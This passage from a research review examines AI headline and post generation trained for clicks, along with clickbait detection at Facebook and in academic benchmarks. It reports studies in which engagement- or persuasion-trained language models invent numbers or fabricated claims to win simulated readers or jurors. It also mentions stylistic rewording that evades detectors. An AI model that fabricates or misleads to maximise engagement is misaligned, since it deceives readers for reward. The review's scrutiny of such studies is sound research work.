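This procedure can't establish as much as the study's title suggests. It keeps a reason if the model writes better headlines with it, by the researchers' measures, and that could happen even if the reason had nothing to do with why Upworthy's readers clicked. For example, an instruction to focus on a protagonist might help mainly by making the text more varied. To find out whether protagonists attract readers, someone would have to write headlines that differ only in that respect and show them to randomly chosen people.

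### What the raters chose

Human evaluators preferred the knowledge-guided model's headlines 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand such studies. Earlier reports of the project gave different figures, so the exact size of the lead deserves little weight. If both percentages come from the same set of choices, the guided model was preferred in about 55% of the cases where evaluators chose one of the two. That lead is real but modest, especially since the standard fine-tuned model used "shocking" in nearly half its headlines.

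This kind of preference is poor evidence of accuracy, since a headline can be pleasant, varied and free of hyperbole and still give the wrong impression of the article. The techniques in K can also mislead. Upworthy's Yoko Ono headline uses both a protagonist and a curiosity gap.

The ratings also don't show that real readers would click. Someone comparing two headlines for a study pays attention to both, whereas a reader on a home page may give each a fraction of a second. Results from the two settings can differ greatly, as they did when Shulman and colleagues tested simple headlines in both. One would most expect ratings to differ from clicks when the headlines are clickbait, since many people dislike it and click on it anyway.

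The best evidence that click-trained writing works on real people comes from advertising. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on their ad text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on pairs of past ads with different text but the same image and target audience. They used its scores as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model tended to write overly long ads, so they subtracted a penalty for length from the reward, and they also subtracted one for moving away from the original model.

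Over ten weeks in 2024, a trial randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that had only learned to imitate good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with the click-trained model, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be trivial or substantial. Those with the click-trained model also used more ad variations each, 19.9 compared with 16.8.

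The experiment answers a question that the Yale ratings leave open, because people who saw these ads did not know they were part of a comparison. It provides little evidence about clickbait, though, because Jiang and colleagues report no measure of whether the ads became more exaggerated or misleading. Each advertiser also chose which suggestions to run, and an advertiser who pays for clicks has some reason to reject text that attracts people who won't buy anything. The researchers would have preferred to train on purchases, but purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. A newspaper that wanted to train on subscriptions would have the same problem.

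### Steering word by word

Whereas the Yale method changes how the model trains, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, leave the writing model unchanged and intervene while it writes. They argue that clickbait and good headlines use the same devices in different amounts. Emphasis is legitimate when it matches the importance of the event and becomes exaggeration when it exceeds it. Similarly, a headline can legitimately hold back a detail if it gives the main fact, but holding back the main fact makes it clickbait.

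They list ten such devices, each with an acceptable and an excessive version. Two smaller models then guide the writing. One estimates how strongly an unfinished headline uses the chosen devices, and the other estimates how likely it is to be clickbait. At each step, the software gives every candidate for the next word a score:

score = log p + λ₁E − λ₂C

Here p is the probability that the writing model gives the word, E is the engagement estimate with that word added, and C is the clickbait estimate. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each estimate affects the score. Words with higher scores are more likely to appear in the headline.

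In an invented example, a headline begins "Budget chief expects a" and the next word may be "shocking" or "long". The writing model gives these words probabilities of 30% and 20%, so the odds favour "shocking" by 1.5 to 1. E is 0.8 for "shocking" and 0.4 for "long", while C is 0.9 and 0.1. With λ₁ at 0.5 and no clickbait guide, the odds on "shocking" rise to 1.8 to 1. Adding the clickbait guide with λ₂ at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 to 1, making "long" the more likely choice.

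With these weights, which Aperstein and colleagues used in their examples, the steering is fairly gentle. Since C lies between 0 and 1, the clickbait guide can change the odds between two words by a factor of 2.7 at most. But it acts on every word, so its influence builds up over a headline.

To train the guides, the researchers used Reuters headlines as neutral examples and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each one as clickbait, using up to three of the devices. They also trained the guides on the beginnings of headlines, because the guides have to score incomplete text. In tests on a separate set of headlines made the same way, the clickbait guide scored a clickbait headline higher than a neutral one more than 99% of the time.

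That figure may overstate how well the model detects clickbait. Every neutral headline came from a news agency with a strict house style, and every clickbait headline came from GPT-4o mini, so a model could separate them by recognising who wrote them. Xu and colleagues' scorer had the same weakness, though in that case a machine wrote the dull headlines. Aperstein and colleagues acknowledge that near-perfect separation is expected with such data, and they did not test the guide on clickbait written by people.

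The labels for individual clickbait techniques are also unreliable. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini to withhold essential details from a story about the debt limit, it wrote "The White House budget chief reveals shocking delay in debt limit", which is heavily exaggerated but withholds little. When they asked for a list or a superlative, it wrote "The dramatic truth behind migrant stowaways caught on a ferry", which contains neither.

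A deeper problem is that the engagement guide was trained on the same clickbait. Its training data contained devices such as curiosity and emphasis either in excess, in the clickbait, or not at all, in the Reuters originals, so it had no examples of headlines that used them well. The two guides therefore push the headline in largely opposite directions, and the result is a compromise that an editor would not necessarily call a good headline.

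The main evidence for the method is a set of five rewritten headlines. One was originally about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract.

| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| Engagement guide only | "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?" |
| Both guides | "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" |

Aperstein and colleagues describe the versions written with both guides as more restrained and informative, but here the opposite seems closer to the truth. The version with both guides states that the company won a deal, but it omits the amount, calls the deal lucrative and hints at a cost to taxpayers that the original never mentioned. In another example, the version with both guides describes a dispute over encryption policy as one over "Encryption Secrets" that took place "Behind Closed Doors". Only one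 of the five, about Arctic drilling, looks clearly plainer than its uncontrolled version, though it still opens with "Frozen ambitions".

### Winning clicks without clickbait

Aperstein and colleagues conclude that optimising for engagement produces clickbait only when nothing restrains the model. Their examples can't support this, because they collected no clicks to show that the restrained headlines were still engaging and no human ratings to show that readers would find them free of clickbait.

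Other evidence makes part of the claim plausible. Headlines with numerals or simple words attracted slightly more clicks at both Upworthy and *The Washington Post*, and a headline can use either without misleading. In two studies by Molina, clickbait made people no more curious than other headlines did. One of the studies kept the story identical and varied a single clickbait feature in its headline. The Yale results show that a model can drop most of its hyperbole and please raters more. Standard fine-tuning seems to have produced far more "shocking" headlines than necessary.

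Withholding facts is a harder case than hyperbole. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found that Upworthy's writers more often lost clicks by giving away too much than too little, so a model that learns from those tests but is forbidden to withhold facts will presumably lose some clicks. The Yale method doesn't forbid withholding, and a curiosity gap is one of the reasons it may give the model for a headline's success. Its headlines became less clickbaity if the term covers only exaggeration, but if it also covers hiding the point of the story, they could have become worse in that respect even as the word "shocking" disappeared.

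Developers can also put limits on a model without deciding what clickbait is. *Beyond Quality* (2025) describes an advertising model that writes several headlines at once and whose training rewards variety as well as quality and predicted clicks. The variety reward directly counters a shrinking vocabulary, although varied headlines can still be misleading.

Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, propose a method that leaves the writing model unchanged. Their software sorts past texts into a few strategies and learns from the outcomes which strategy suits which article. It then draws headlines from the original model until one fits the chosen strategy. It can choose only strategies that the original model already uses with some minimum frequency.

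That minimum limits how much more common any habit can become. If it is 10%, no kind of headline can become more than ten times as common as it was, so "shocking" could rise from 0.7% to 7% but not to 43.7%. It also means the system can never write a headline much better than the original model's best. The limit applies to misleading and honest headlines alike, so a publisher would still need someone to check the headline against the article.

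## Language models competing for a simulated audience

Most studies of headline-writing models measured how sensational, varied or appealing the headlines were, but not whether they were true. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for attention makes a model write false things about the news. They trained two small language models to write social media posts that would win likes, then counted the posts containing numbers that were not in the original article. After training, the share of such posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model and fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for the other.

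The title alludes to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* explains that Alexander used the god Moloch's name for races to the bottom, in which competition pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants.

### Two posts and twenty film characters

The two models were Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. El and Zou gave them 1,024 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles for training and kept another 1,024 for evaluation. For each training article, a model wrote two posts, with instructions to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

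Twenty simulated readers then compared the two posts. GPT-4o mini played all of them, using short biographies of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and Alexander, the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader wrote down some thoughts and chose one post to like, and the post with more votes won. The readers saw the posts but not the article, so they could not reliably tell an invented number from a real one.

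El and Zou tried two ways of learning from the votes. *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the losing post and trains the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The loss is:

loss = −log π(w | article)

Here w is the winning post with its reasoning, and π is the probability the model gives it. Unlike direct preference optimisation, this method does not train the model to make the losing post less likely.

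The other method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict what the readers wrote:

loss = −log π(w | article) − Σ log π(tᵢ | article, both posts)

The sum covers all 20 readers, and tᵢ is the comment from reader i. A vote records only which post won, but in a comment the reader might say that the opening was gripping or the ending dull. El and Zou hoped that predicting the comments would teach the model which parts of a post worked.

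### A check for invented numbers

El and Zou used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check each post for disinformation. The only test was whether the post introduced "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that the source did not explicitly contain. A post that blamed the wrong person for a crime would pass if it added no new numbers.

The disinformation check can also be harsh. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, the model trained with rejection fine-tuning correctly gave "at least 78", and the model trained with text feedback gave 80. The last figure is wrong, but it looks more like careless rounding than disinformation, which usually means a deliberate falsehood.

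The example also suggests how the rate could rise even if the model copied each number as accurately as before. Only posts with numbers can fail the check, so more posts would fail if training led the model to use more numbers. Real readers slightly prefer headlines with numerals, and simulated readers may well prefer them too.

El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human judgement on 20 posts, half of which GPT-4o had flagged. The two agreed on 18. The human check found disinformation in one of the ten posts that GPT-4o had not flagged. Ten posts are far too few to estimate how often GPT-4o misses disinformation, but even a low miss rate could greatly change the count. GPT-4o flagged about 17 of the untrained Qwen's 1,024 posts. If one in ten of the rest also contained disinformation, there would be about 100 more such posts.

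### Opposite results from two models

The table gives the results for posts about the evaluation articles. The win rate is how often the simulated readers preferred the trained model's post to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Model | Win rate | Posts with invented numbers | Approximate number out of 1,024 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 17 | – |
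| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 41 | +139.2% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 49 | +188.6% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 80 | – |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 68 | −14.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 57 | −28.9% |

The 188.6% increase in Qwen's disinformation rate is correct, but it is so large partly because Qwen invented so few numbers to begin with. The abstract reports it alongside a "7.5% engagement boost", which is a gain in percentage points. The win rate rose by 7.5 points, or 15% in relative terms, while the disinformation rate rose by 3.1 points, or 188.6%.

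Averaging relative changes across models is even more misleading. With text feedback, the share of posts with invented numbers rose 188.6% for one model and fell 28.9% for the other, an average increase of about 80%. But in an equal mixture of posts from the two models, that share would rise only from 4.72% to 5.16%.

Qwen's increase is too big to attribute to chance in which posts failed the check (z is about 4.0). Llama's decrease under text feedback is borderline (z is about 2.0). El and Zou report small standard deviations for these rates, but they come from running the check three times, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the models were retrained.

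Invented numbers also can't explain most of Qwen's gain in popularity. Even if the readers had chosen the trained model's post every time it contained an invented number, the model would still have won about 55% of the remaining comparisons. Some of the posts that passed the check may have been misleading in other ways, however.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. All four trained models again beat their untrained versions, by 2.4 to 5.8 points. Only Qwen trained with text feedback invented more numbers, with its rate rising from 2.70% to 4.79%. Qwen's rate fell slightly with rejection fine-tuning, and Llama's fell with both methods. Across both audiences, training made posts more popular in all eight cases and reduced invented numbers in five.

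The untrained models' rates also differed between the two experiments, at 1.66% and 2.70% for Qwen and 7.78% and 5.86% for Llama. The audience can't have caused this, because the untrained models hadn't learned from either one. Llama's 2.25-point drop in the main experiment is only slightly larger than the gap between its two starting rates, so it is weak evidence that training made Llama more accurate. Qwen's rise with text feedback is more convincing because it appeared with both audiences.

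El and Zou acknowledge that the disinformation results depend on how they describe the audience. They suggest that false claims may appeal to a reader's worldview or life experience, which the biographies include and the demographic profiles leave out.

The same training gave more consistent results for election speeches and sales pitches. Populist language and misrepresentation of products increased in all eight cases, though misrepresentation was rare before training. With text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. In the abstract, this 14.0% relative increase appears beside a 6.3% gain in sales that came from a different method, rejection fine-tuning. For elections, Llama's gain in votes appears beside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

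### Simulated readers and real ones

The most obvious objection is that no real person read the posts. DeepLearning.AI's *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* (2026) called the use of a few simulated personas a significant limitation. Language models also misjudge which headlines people click on, which is a reason to doubt that one small model can predict likes.

Research on simulated people gives more specific reasons for doubt. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchases and found that the errors were concentrated among people who did not buy. El and Zou's simulated readers had to like one of the two posts, whereas people scrolling through a feed can ignore both. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated people changed their opinions much as real people did, but only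 when they started with realistic views. Dorothy's biography includes no views on most current news.

El and Zou's main reply is a test with people, but it covered only sales. They showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by the model before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), and the simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

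This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can make a sales pitch more appealing to real ones. But the close match is partly luck. Even if all 925 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 53.0% to 59.4%, and the estimate is less certain than that because the same 38 people made repeated choices.

The test also can't show whether people reward false claims, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a false claim. El and Zou note that real users might recognise and punish fabrications, which could weaken the effect.

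They also argue that AI agents may increasingly shop on people's behalf, which would make simulated customers realistic. This is a reasonable point about online shops, but it applies less to the social media experiment as long as people read the news themselves.

Another problem is that the simulated readers may favor writing that resembles their own. El and Zou raise this possibility for text feedback, which trains the model on comments written by GPT-4o mini. Qwen may have gained likes partly because training made its writing more like that of the model judging it.

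### From posts to headlines

Repeating the experiment with headlines instead of social media posts might produce fewer invented numbers and more curiosity gaps. Readers see a whole post before they like it, so withholding the main fact probably works less well in a post than in a headline. Posts also have room for more details, and so for more mistakes.

Phone notifications are closer to headlines, and *PushGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes them for videos, uses real click data. It reports that mentioning an idol's name or a specific number often made people much more likely to click. The paper also describes experiments with direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, but leaves both for later versions because a model rewarded for clicks could start inventing such details. These findings suggest that Qwen's simulated readers resembled real ones in some ways.

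### Whether competition was the cause

El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones, so the change may have come from the votes or from further training of any kind. Training another copy of the model on posts picked by coin toss would help distinguish between these explanations.

Other experiments show that this is a serious possibility. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned the same Llama model on harmless text about unpopular aesthetic tastes. An AI judge then rated 5.9% of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions as misaligned. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), fine-tuning on Reddit posts made language models less truthful. The concern applies particularly to text feedback, because that method trains the model on readers' comments as well as on its own posts.

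*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a better comparison, between models trained on answers that biased simulated users preferred and models trained on answers that normal simulated users preferred. The first group became more dishonest. Since both groups were trained, the difference must come from which answers the users preferred.

During training, each model's drafts competed only with each other, and no rival model adapted in response. The experiment therefore tests the effect of pleasing an audience, not the escalating race to the bottom that El and Zou warn about. Real competition could also help readers. According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), users can benefit from choosing among several AI systems with flawed aims if some mixture of those aims comes close to what the users want. That benefit depends on variety among the systems, and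 two drafts from one model offer little of it.

The closest thing to a replication used historical criminal trials. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to act as a prosecutor and persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check for invented claims of all kinds, not just invented numbers. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief in guilt moved over three rounds of argument.

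Training increased how far Qwen3-8B moved a juror who began at 10% belief in guilt, from an average of 37 percentage points to 86. Its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The 4-billion-parameter version also fabricated claims in more trials when it trained against this juror than against one who began undecided, which suggests that pressure to persuade contributes to fabrication. The models also invented more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice. However, the same AI model played the juror and checked the arguments for fabrications, and again no real people took part.

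Wei and colleagues then asked the trained models whether their invented claims were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same fabrications, even when they weren't playing the prosecutor. Some of the false claims therefore came from confusion rather than deceit, and El and Zou's check can't distinguish between the two.

Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. The best remedy combined instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the models only to recognise fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

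## Facebook's clickbait filter and the detection of clickbait

In 2014 Facebook's News Feed, the software that decides which posts each user sees, was helping clickbait spread. Headlines that revealed little got many clicks, so the software showed them to more people and placed them higher. El-Arini and Tang (2014) described the problem for Facebook in *News Feed FYI* and announced a change to address it. In 80% of cases, users surveyed by Facebook preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook acted on this preference, even though it conflicted with what users clicked.

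### Watching what readers do next

El-Arini and Tang defined "click-baiting" as posting a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. This definition covers headlines that withhold information but not those that exaggerate. Facebook looked for such posts by examining what people did after they clicked.

One signal was how soon readers returned to Facebook after clicking a link. Someone who spends several minutes on an article is more likely to have found it worth reading than someone who returns at once. The other signal was the number of likes, comments and shares a link received relative to its clicks. If two links each get 1,000 clicks, but 80 readers like or comment on the first and only five do so on the second, the second looks more like clickbait.

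These signals measure some of what clicks miss, and they work in any language and with any new phrasing. They also mislead in predictable ways. A reader checking whether the schools are closed may find the answer in five seconds and leave satisfied. Few people click "Like" on news of a death, however carefully they have read it.

The opposite mistake could occur with Upworthy, whose pages often put a curiosity headline above a long YouTube video. The Awl's *Platform Patched* argues that the headlines made people click, the videos made them stay, and Facebook took both as signs of a good post. A signal based on time away could therefore favour Upworthy, the publisher best known for withholding the point of a story.

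### Reading the headline

Two years later Facebook was still getting complaints, so it began to examine the headlines themselves. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, explain that the company sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information people need to understand what the article is about, and whether they exaggerated the article and so created misleading expectations. A team at Facebook reviewed thousands of the headlines, and its members checked one another's decisions.

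The software then looked for phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines and rare in others, much as many spam filters do. Facebook did not publish its formula, but in a simple spam filter each phrase changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × P(phrase | clickbait) / P(phrase | other headlines)

Suppose one headline in ten is clickbait, so the odds that a headline is clickbait are 1 to 9. If "you'll never believe" appears in 2% of clickbait headlines and 0.01% of others, finding the phrase in a headline multiplies those odds by 200. This raises the probability that the headline is clickbait from 10% to about 96%.

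A list of phrases works better for detecting headlines that withhold information than for detecting ones that exaggerate. Peysakhovich and Hendrix's example of exaggeration is "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", which misleads because apples are bad only for people who eat too many. The people labelling headlines could know that, but a list of phrases contains no such facts, and "Cigarettes Are Actually Bad For You" uses almost the same words and is true.

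The 2016 system penalised whole websites and Facebook Pages that "consistently" posted clickbait, and lifted the penalty if they stopped. It could therefore miss clickbait from occasional offenders, and it penalised frequent offenders' honest headlines along with their clickbait. In 2017 Facebook began to judge individual posts as well. Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) report in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that the company had by then categorised hundreds of thousands of headlines.

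The 2017 update also split the classifier into two signals, one for withholding information and one for exaggeration, because Facebook had found that this detected both better. The split makes sense, since the two have little vocabulary in common. "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…" withholds what she saw, while "Ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth" exaggerates what the tea can do. Facebook also started testing the system in languages other than English, and in 2018 extended it to ten more, including Hindi, Russian and Indonesian.

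None of the three announcements gives an error rate. Facebook told publishers that most Pages would see no significant change, but Nieman Lab expected the 2017 update to unnerve publishers whose idea of clickbait differed from Facebook's.

### Did Facebook bring down Upworthy?

According to a common account, Facebook penalised misleading headlines in November 2013 and Upworthy collapsed as a result. Munger (2019) gives this account in *All the News That's Fit to Click*, as does *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019), which adds that Facebook did this by measuring how long people spent on a story.

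Facebook's own announcements don't fit those dates. The company announced the time signal in August 2014. *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* (Kacholia and Ji, 2013) describes the company's December 2013 update, which promoted "high quality" articles over meme photos, but does not mention headlines or clickbait.

Upworthy's monthly visitors fell from a peak of 87 million to 68 million in December 2013, 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million that November, according to figures the company gave NPR (2017). More than half of that loss came at least seven months before Facebook announced its first measure against clickbait, in August 2014.

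The December 2013 update may have caused the early drop, but the evidence is mixed. Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* reports that several other viral publishers lost traffic between November and January, including Elite Daily, which was down 47%. Over the same months, BuzzFeed grew from 22.6 million users to 26 million, although it also depended heavily on social media. Digiday suggests that readers might have been getting tired of the style.

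Upworthy changed its explanation for its falling traffic. In 2014 its leaders blamed themselves, according to the Benton Institute's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014). In 2017 its co-founder Eli Pariser told NPR that a big part of the reason was that Facebook wanted to promote its own content. He also admitted that some of Upworthy's headlines had been clickbait, and named one he considered misleading: "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind."

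### How publishers adapted

The evidence that the later updates hurt curiosity headlines is better. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* cites figures from BuzzSumo, which tracks article shares. Users shared the top curiosity headlines millions of times before the 2017 update, but only two such posts passed 200,000 shares afterwards.

The fall was probably too steep to be chance, but the update may not have caused it, because sharing of all kinds was declining and BuzzSumo had no comparable group of posts that the update did not affect. Viral publishers' decline also doesn't point to any one update, because it was gradual. Nieman Lab reported from BuzzSumo's data that shares of stories from publishers such as Upworthy and Playbuzz had been falling since 2015, while *The Economist* and *Harvard Business Review* did better.

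*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compared reactions to news posts with reactions to a comparison group of posts from shops, sports leagues and streaming services, which Facebook's measures against news should not have affected. Those measures, like the 2018 change to how the feed ranks posts, covered much more than clickbait.

Upworthy responded to its losses by relying less on headlines. It let some of its writers go, hired others, and dropped the job title "curator", according to Fortune (2015). Its editorial staff of about 30 now included fact-checkers. It also moved into video, which Facebook was then promoting. That did not bring readers back to its site. Nieman Lab reports that comScore counted 8.5 million visitors in February 2016, less than half as many as a year earlier. But in 2017 Upworthy told NPR that its posts and videos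 reached about 200 million people a month inside Facebook, where people could watch without clicking a headline.

Other publishers may have changed their wording instead. BuzzSumo found that between March and May 2017 the most successful phrase in Facebook headlines was "will make you", usually followed by a promised emotion. It also noted more "tribal and partisan sharing". *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* cites a 2016 *New York Post* headline as an example, "Democrats are freaking out over a possible President Trump". The headline withholds nothing, so a filter that looks for missing facts should let it through.

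The example and other emotional headlines predate Facebook's filter, so the filter can't have created the style. It could still have made the style relatively more profitable, because any filter that penalises some ways of attracting attention gives an advantage to the ways it misses.

Readers' reactions may limit clickbait too. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), at Jönköping University in Sweden, describes a study of German news outlets which found that interactions such as likes and shares rose with the proportion of clickbait in an outlet's posts, up to about 21% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter, and then fell. Outlets seemed to look for this limit by trial and error and by copying one another. An outlet that acted on this finding would still post clickbait, and would post more if it were below the limit.

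### A detector that learned to recognise Wikinews

Researchers outside Facebook have published their data and error rates, so their detectors give a better idea of how well software can detect clickbait. Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues (2016) described an influential early detector in *Stop Clickbait*. They collected 8,069 headlines from five sites that published a lot of clickbait, including BuzzFeed and Upworthy. Six volunteers labelled the headlines, with at least three judging each one, and found 7,623 to be clickbait.

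Chakraborty and colleagues took their ordinary headlines from Wikinews, a news site that volunteers write under strict style rules. They assumed that these rules kept clickbait out, so they did not have the headlines labelled.

They then trained a classifier on 7,500 headlines of each kind, using 14 features such as headline length, exaggerated words and common phrases. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 76% for a fixed list of clickbait phrases.

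The weakness is that every ordinary headline came from Wikinews and none of the clickbait did. The classifier could score well by learning to recognise Wikinews, and much of what distinguishes the two groups has little to do with clickbait:

| | Clickbait sites | Wikinews |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 10 words | 7 words |
| Headlines with contractions such as "you'll" | about 22% | 0.6% |
| Very common words ("the", "of") as a share of all words | 45% | 18% |
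| Frequent grammatical subjects | dog, girls, guys, kids, mom | bomb, court, earthquake, police |

The last row is the most worrying because a detector trained on these headlines may learn to treat dogs as a sign of clickbait and earthquakes as a sign of ordinary news. It could then flag a plain report about a dog show and pass a headline that withholds an earthquake's death toll. Fixing this requires people to label both clickbait and ordinary headlines from the same publishers. Adding more headlines from the sites already in the dataset would not help.

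Chakraborty and colleagues tested their detector on other sites with a browser extension that marked suspected clickbait. Thirty-seven people used it for a month and reported its mistakes. Based on their reports, it was right 94% of the time. This is encouraging, because the sites included CNN and *The New York Times*, which had supplied no training data. But the 94% figure counts mistakes that users didn't notice or report as correct. On *The New York Times*, 17% of the headlines it flagged were not clickbait, compared with none on BuzzFeed, which had supplied training data.

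The researchers also asked 12 regular news readers which of 200 clickbait headlines they would like to block. For an average pair of readers, only 15% of the headlines that either wanted to block were chosen by both. If each had picked 50, they would have had about 13 in common, compared with 12 or 13 if they had picked at random. The extension therefore learned each user's preferences separately, which a platform can't do if it applies one filter to everyone.

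### Five judges and a four-point scale

The Clickbait Challenge 2017, a competition for detectors, avoided the problem with Wikinews. Its organisers collected 38,517 tweets from 27 large news publishers, ranging from BuzzFeed and Breitbart to the BBC and *The Wall Street Journal*, and had people judge every tweet. They used at most ten tweets per publisher per day over five months. Potthast (2018) explains in *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter* that they chose the sample to avoid bias towards particular publishers or topics.

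Potthast and Hagen (2018), in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017*, argue for rating how strongly a tweet clickbaits rather than whether it does, because every tweet with a link is meant to get a click. Five paid workers rated each tweet as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. The tweet "Illegal immigrant numbers in US hit lowest level in a decade under Barack Obama" scored near the bottom of the scale. Pictures complicated the task because they can reveal information withheld from the text.

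The workers often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.21 on the four-point scale and 0.36 when the organisers merged the ratings into clickbait and not clickbait. If about a quarter of the ratings were clickbait, a kappa of 0.36 means two workers agreed on about 76% of tweets, compared with about 63% by chance.

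Careless workers probably don't explain the low agreement, because trained experts had reached almost the same kappa, 0.35, on an earlier and smaller collection. The volunteers in Chakraborty and colleagues' study reached 0.79, but they were judging headlines from sites chosen for their clickbait, and such extreme cases can be easier to agree on than everyday news.

### What won

Competitors had to give each tweet a score from 0 to 1. They trained their detectors on 19,538 tweets, and the organisers ran the finished programs on 18,979 others that the competitors never saw. The main measure was mean squared error, the average of:

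(detector's score − workers' average rating)²

If the workers' ratings average 0.6 and the detector gives 0.4, the squared error for that tweet is 0.04. Squaring makes one large miss count more than several small ones adding up to the same total.

Of the 100 teams that registered, 13 submitted a working detector. The winner, Yiwei Zhou's "zingel", had a mean squared error of 0.033, which means its scores were typically off by about 0.18 on the scale. Giving every tweet the average score would have been off by 0.27, and five of the 13 detectors did worse than that.

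The organisers also reported how well the detectors sorted tweets into two classes. *Precision* is the share of flagged tweets that the workers judged to be clickbait, *recall* is the share of all clickbait that the detector flags, and *F1* combines the two.

| Detector | Mean squared error | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zingel (winner) | 0.033 | 72% | 65% | 0.68 | 86% |
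| Organisers' own detector | 0.044 | 76% | 43% | 0.55 | 83% |
| torpedo | 0.079 | 53% | 84% | 0.65 | 79% |

An accuracy of 86% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 76% of the time. The training data had one clickbait tweet for every 3.1 others, according to *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts* (2017), a paper by one of the competing teams. Zingel missed about a third of the clickbait, and more than a quarter of the tweets it flagged were not clickbait.

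A detector's rank depends on the measure used. Torpedo came ninth by mean squared error but fourth by F1, because it caught most of the clickbait but gave scores that were too high. A platform that wants to demote only clear cases would prefer zingel, while a browser extension that only adds a warning might do better with torpedo.

Zingel, the best detector in the competition, was a neural network that used only the text of the tweet. It beat several detectors that also used the linked article, and some that used the image. The text may be enough to predict people's ratings, since the wording usually shows whether a tweet is meant to tease. But without the article, Zingel could not be used to check whether the article contained what its headline led readers to expect.

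Three earlier papers reported F1 scores of around 0.75 for their detectors, and three others reported scores of around 0.95. Potthast and Hagen advise caution about these scores because of flaws in the data. The score on the more carefully chosen tweets was lower, and is probably closer to what a detector would achieve on ordinary news.

### Newer language models

Fine-tuned language models have since replaced the small networks of 2017. Aperstein and colleagues report in their review that models only asked whether a headline is clickbait do reasonably well in several languages, but not as well as models fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning can work with few labelled examples and the headline alone. This matters for languages such as Urdu, which have far less labelled text. Researchers have had some success with embeddings in these languages.

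The same pattern appeared when Jung and An compared models at predicting clicks, but the reasons may differ. Unlike clicks, which record what readers did, clickbait labels record the opinions of a group of judges, so a fine-tuned model may do better partly by learning those judges' standards. That part of its advantage would disappear with other judges. A convincing test would be to train a detector on headlines from some publishers and evaluate it on headlines from others, labelled by different people.

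Detectors can also miss clickbait that has been reworded. In *Emotion-Aware Clickbait Attack in Social Media*, Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) tested two fine-tuned detectors that recognised nearly all of a set of clickbait. Both missed more of it after a language model changed its style. The set contained no ordinary headlines, so the test could not measure false alarms.

### Does clickbait get more clicks?

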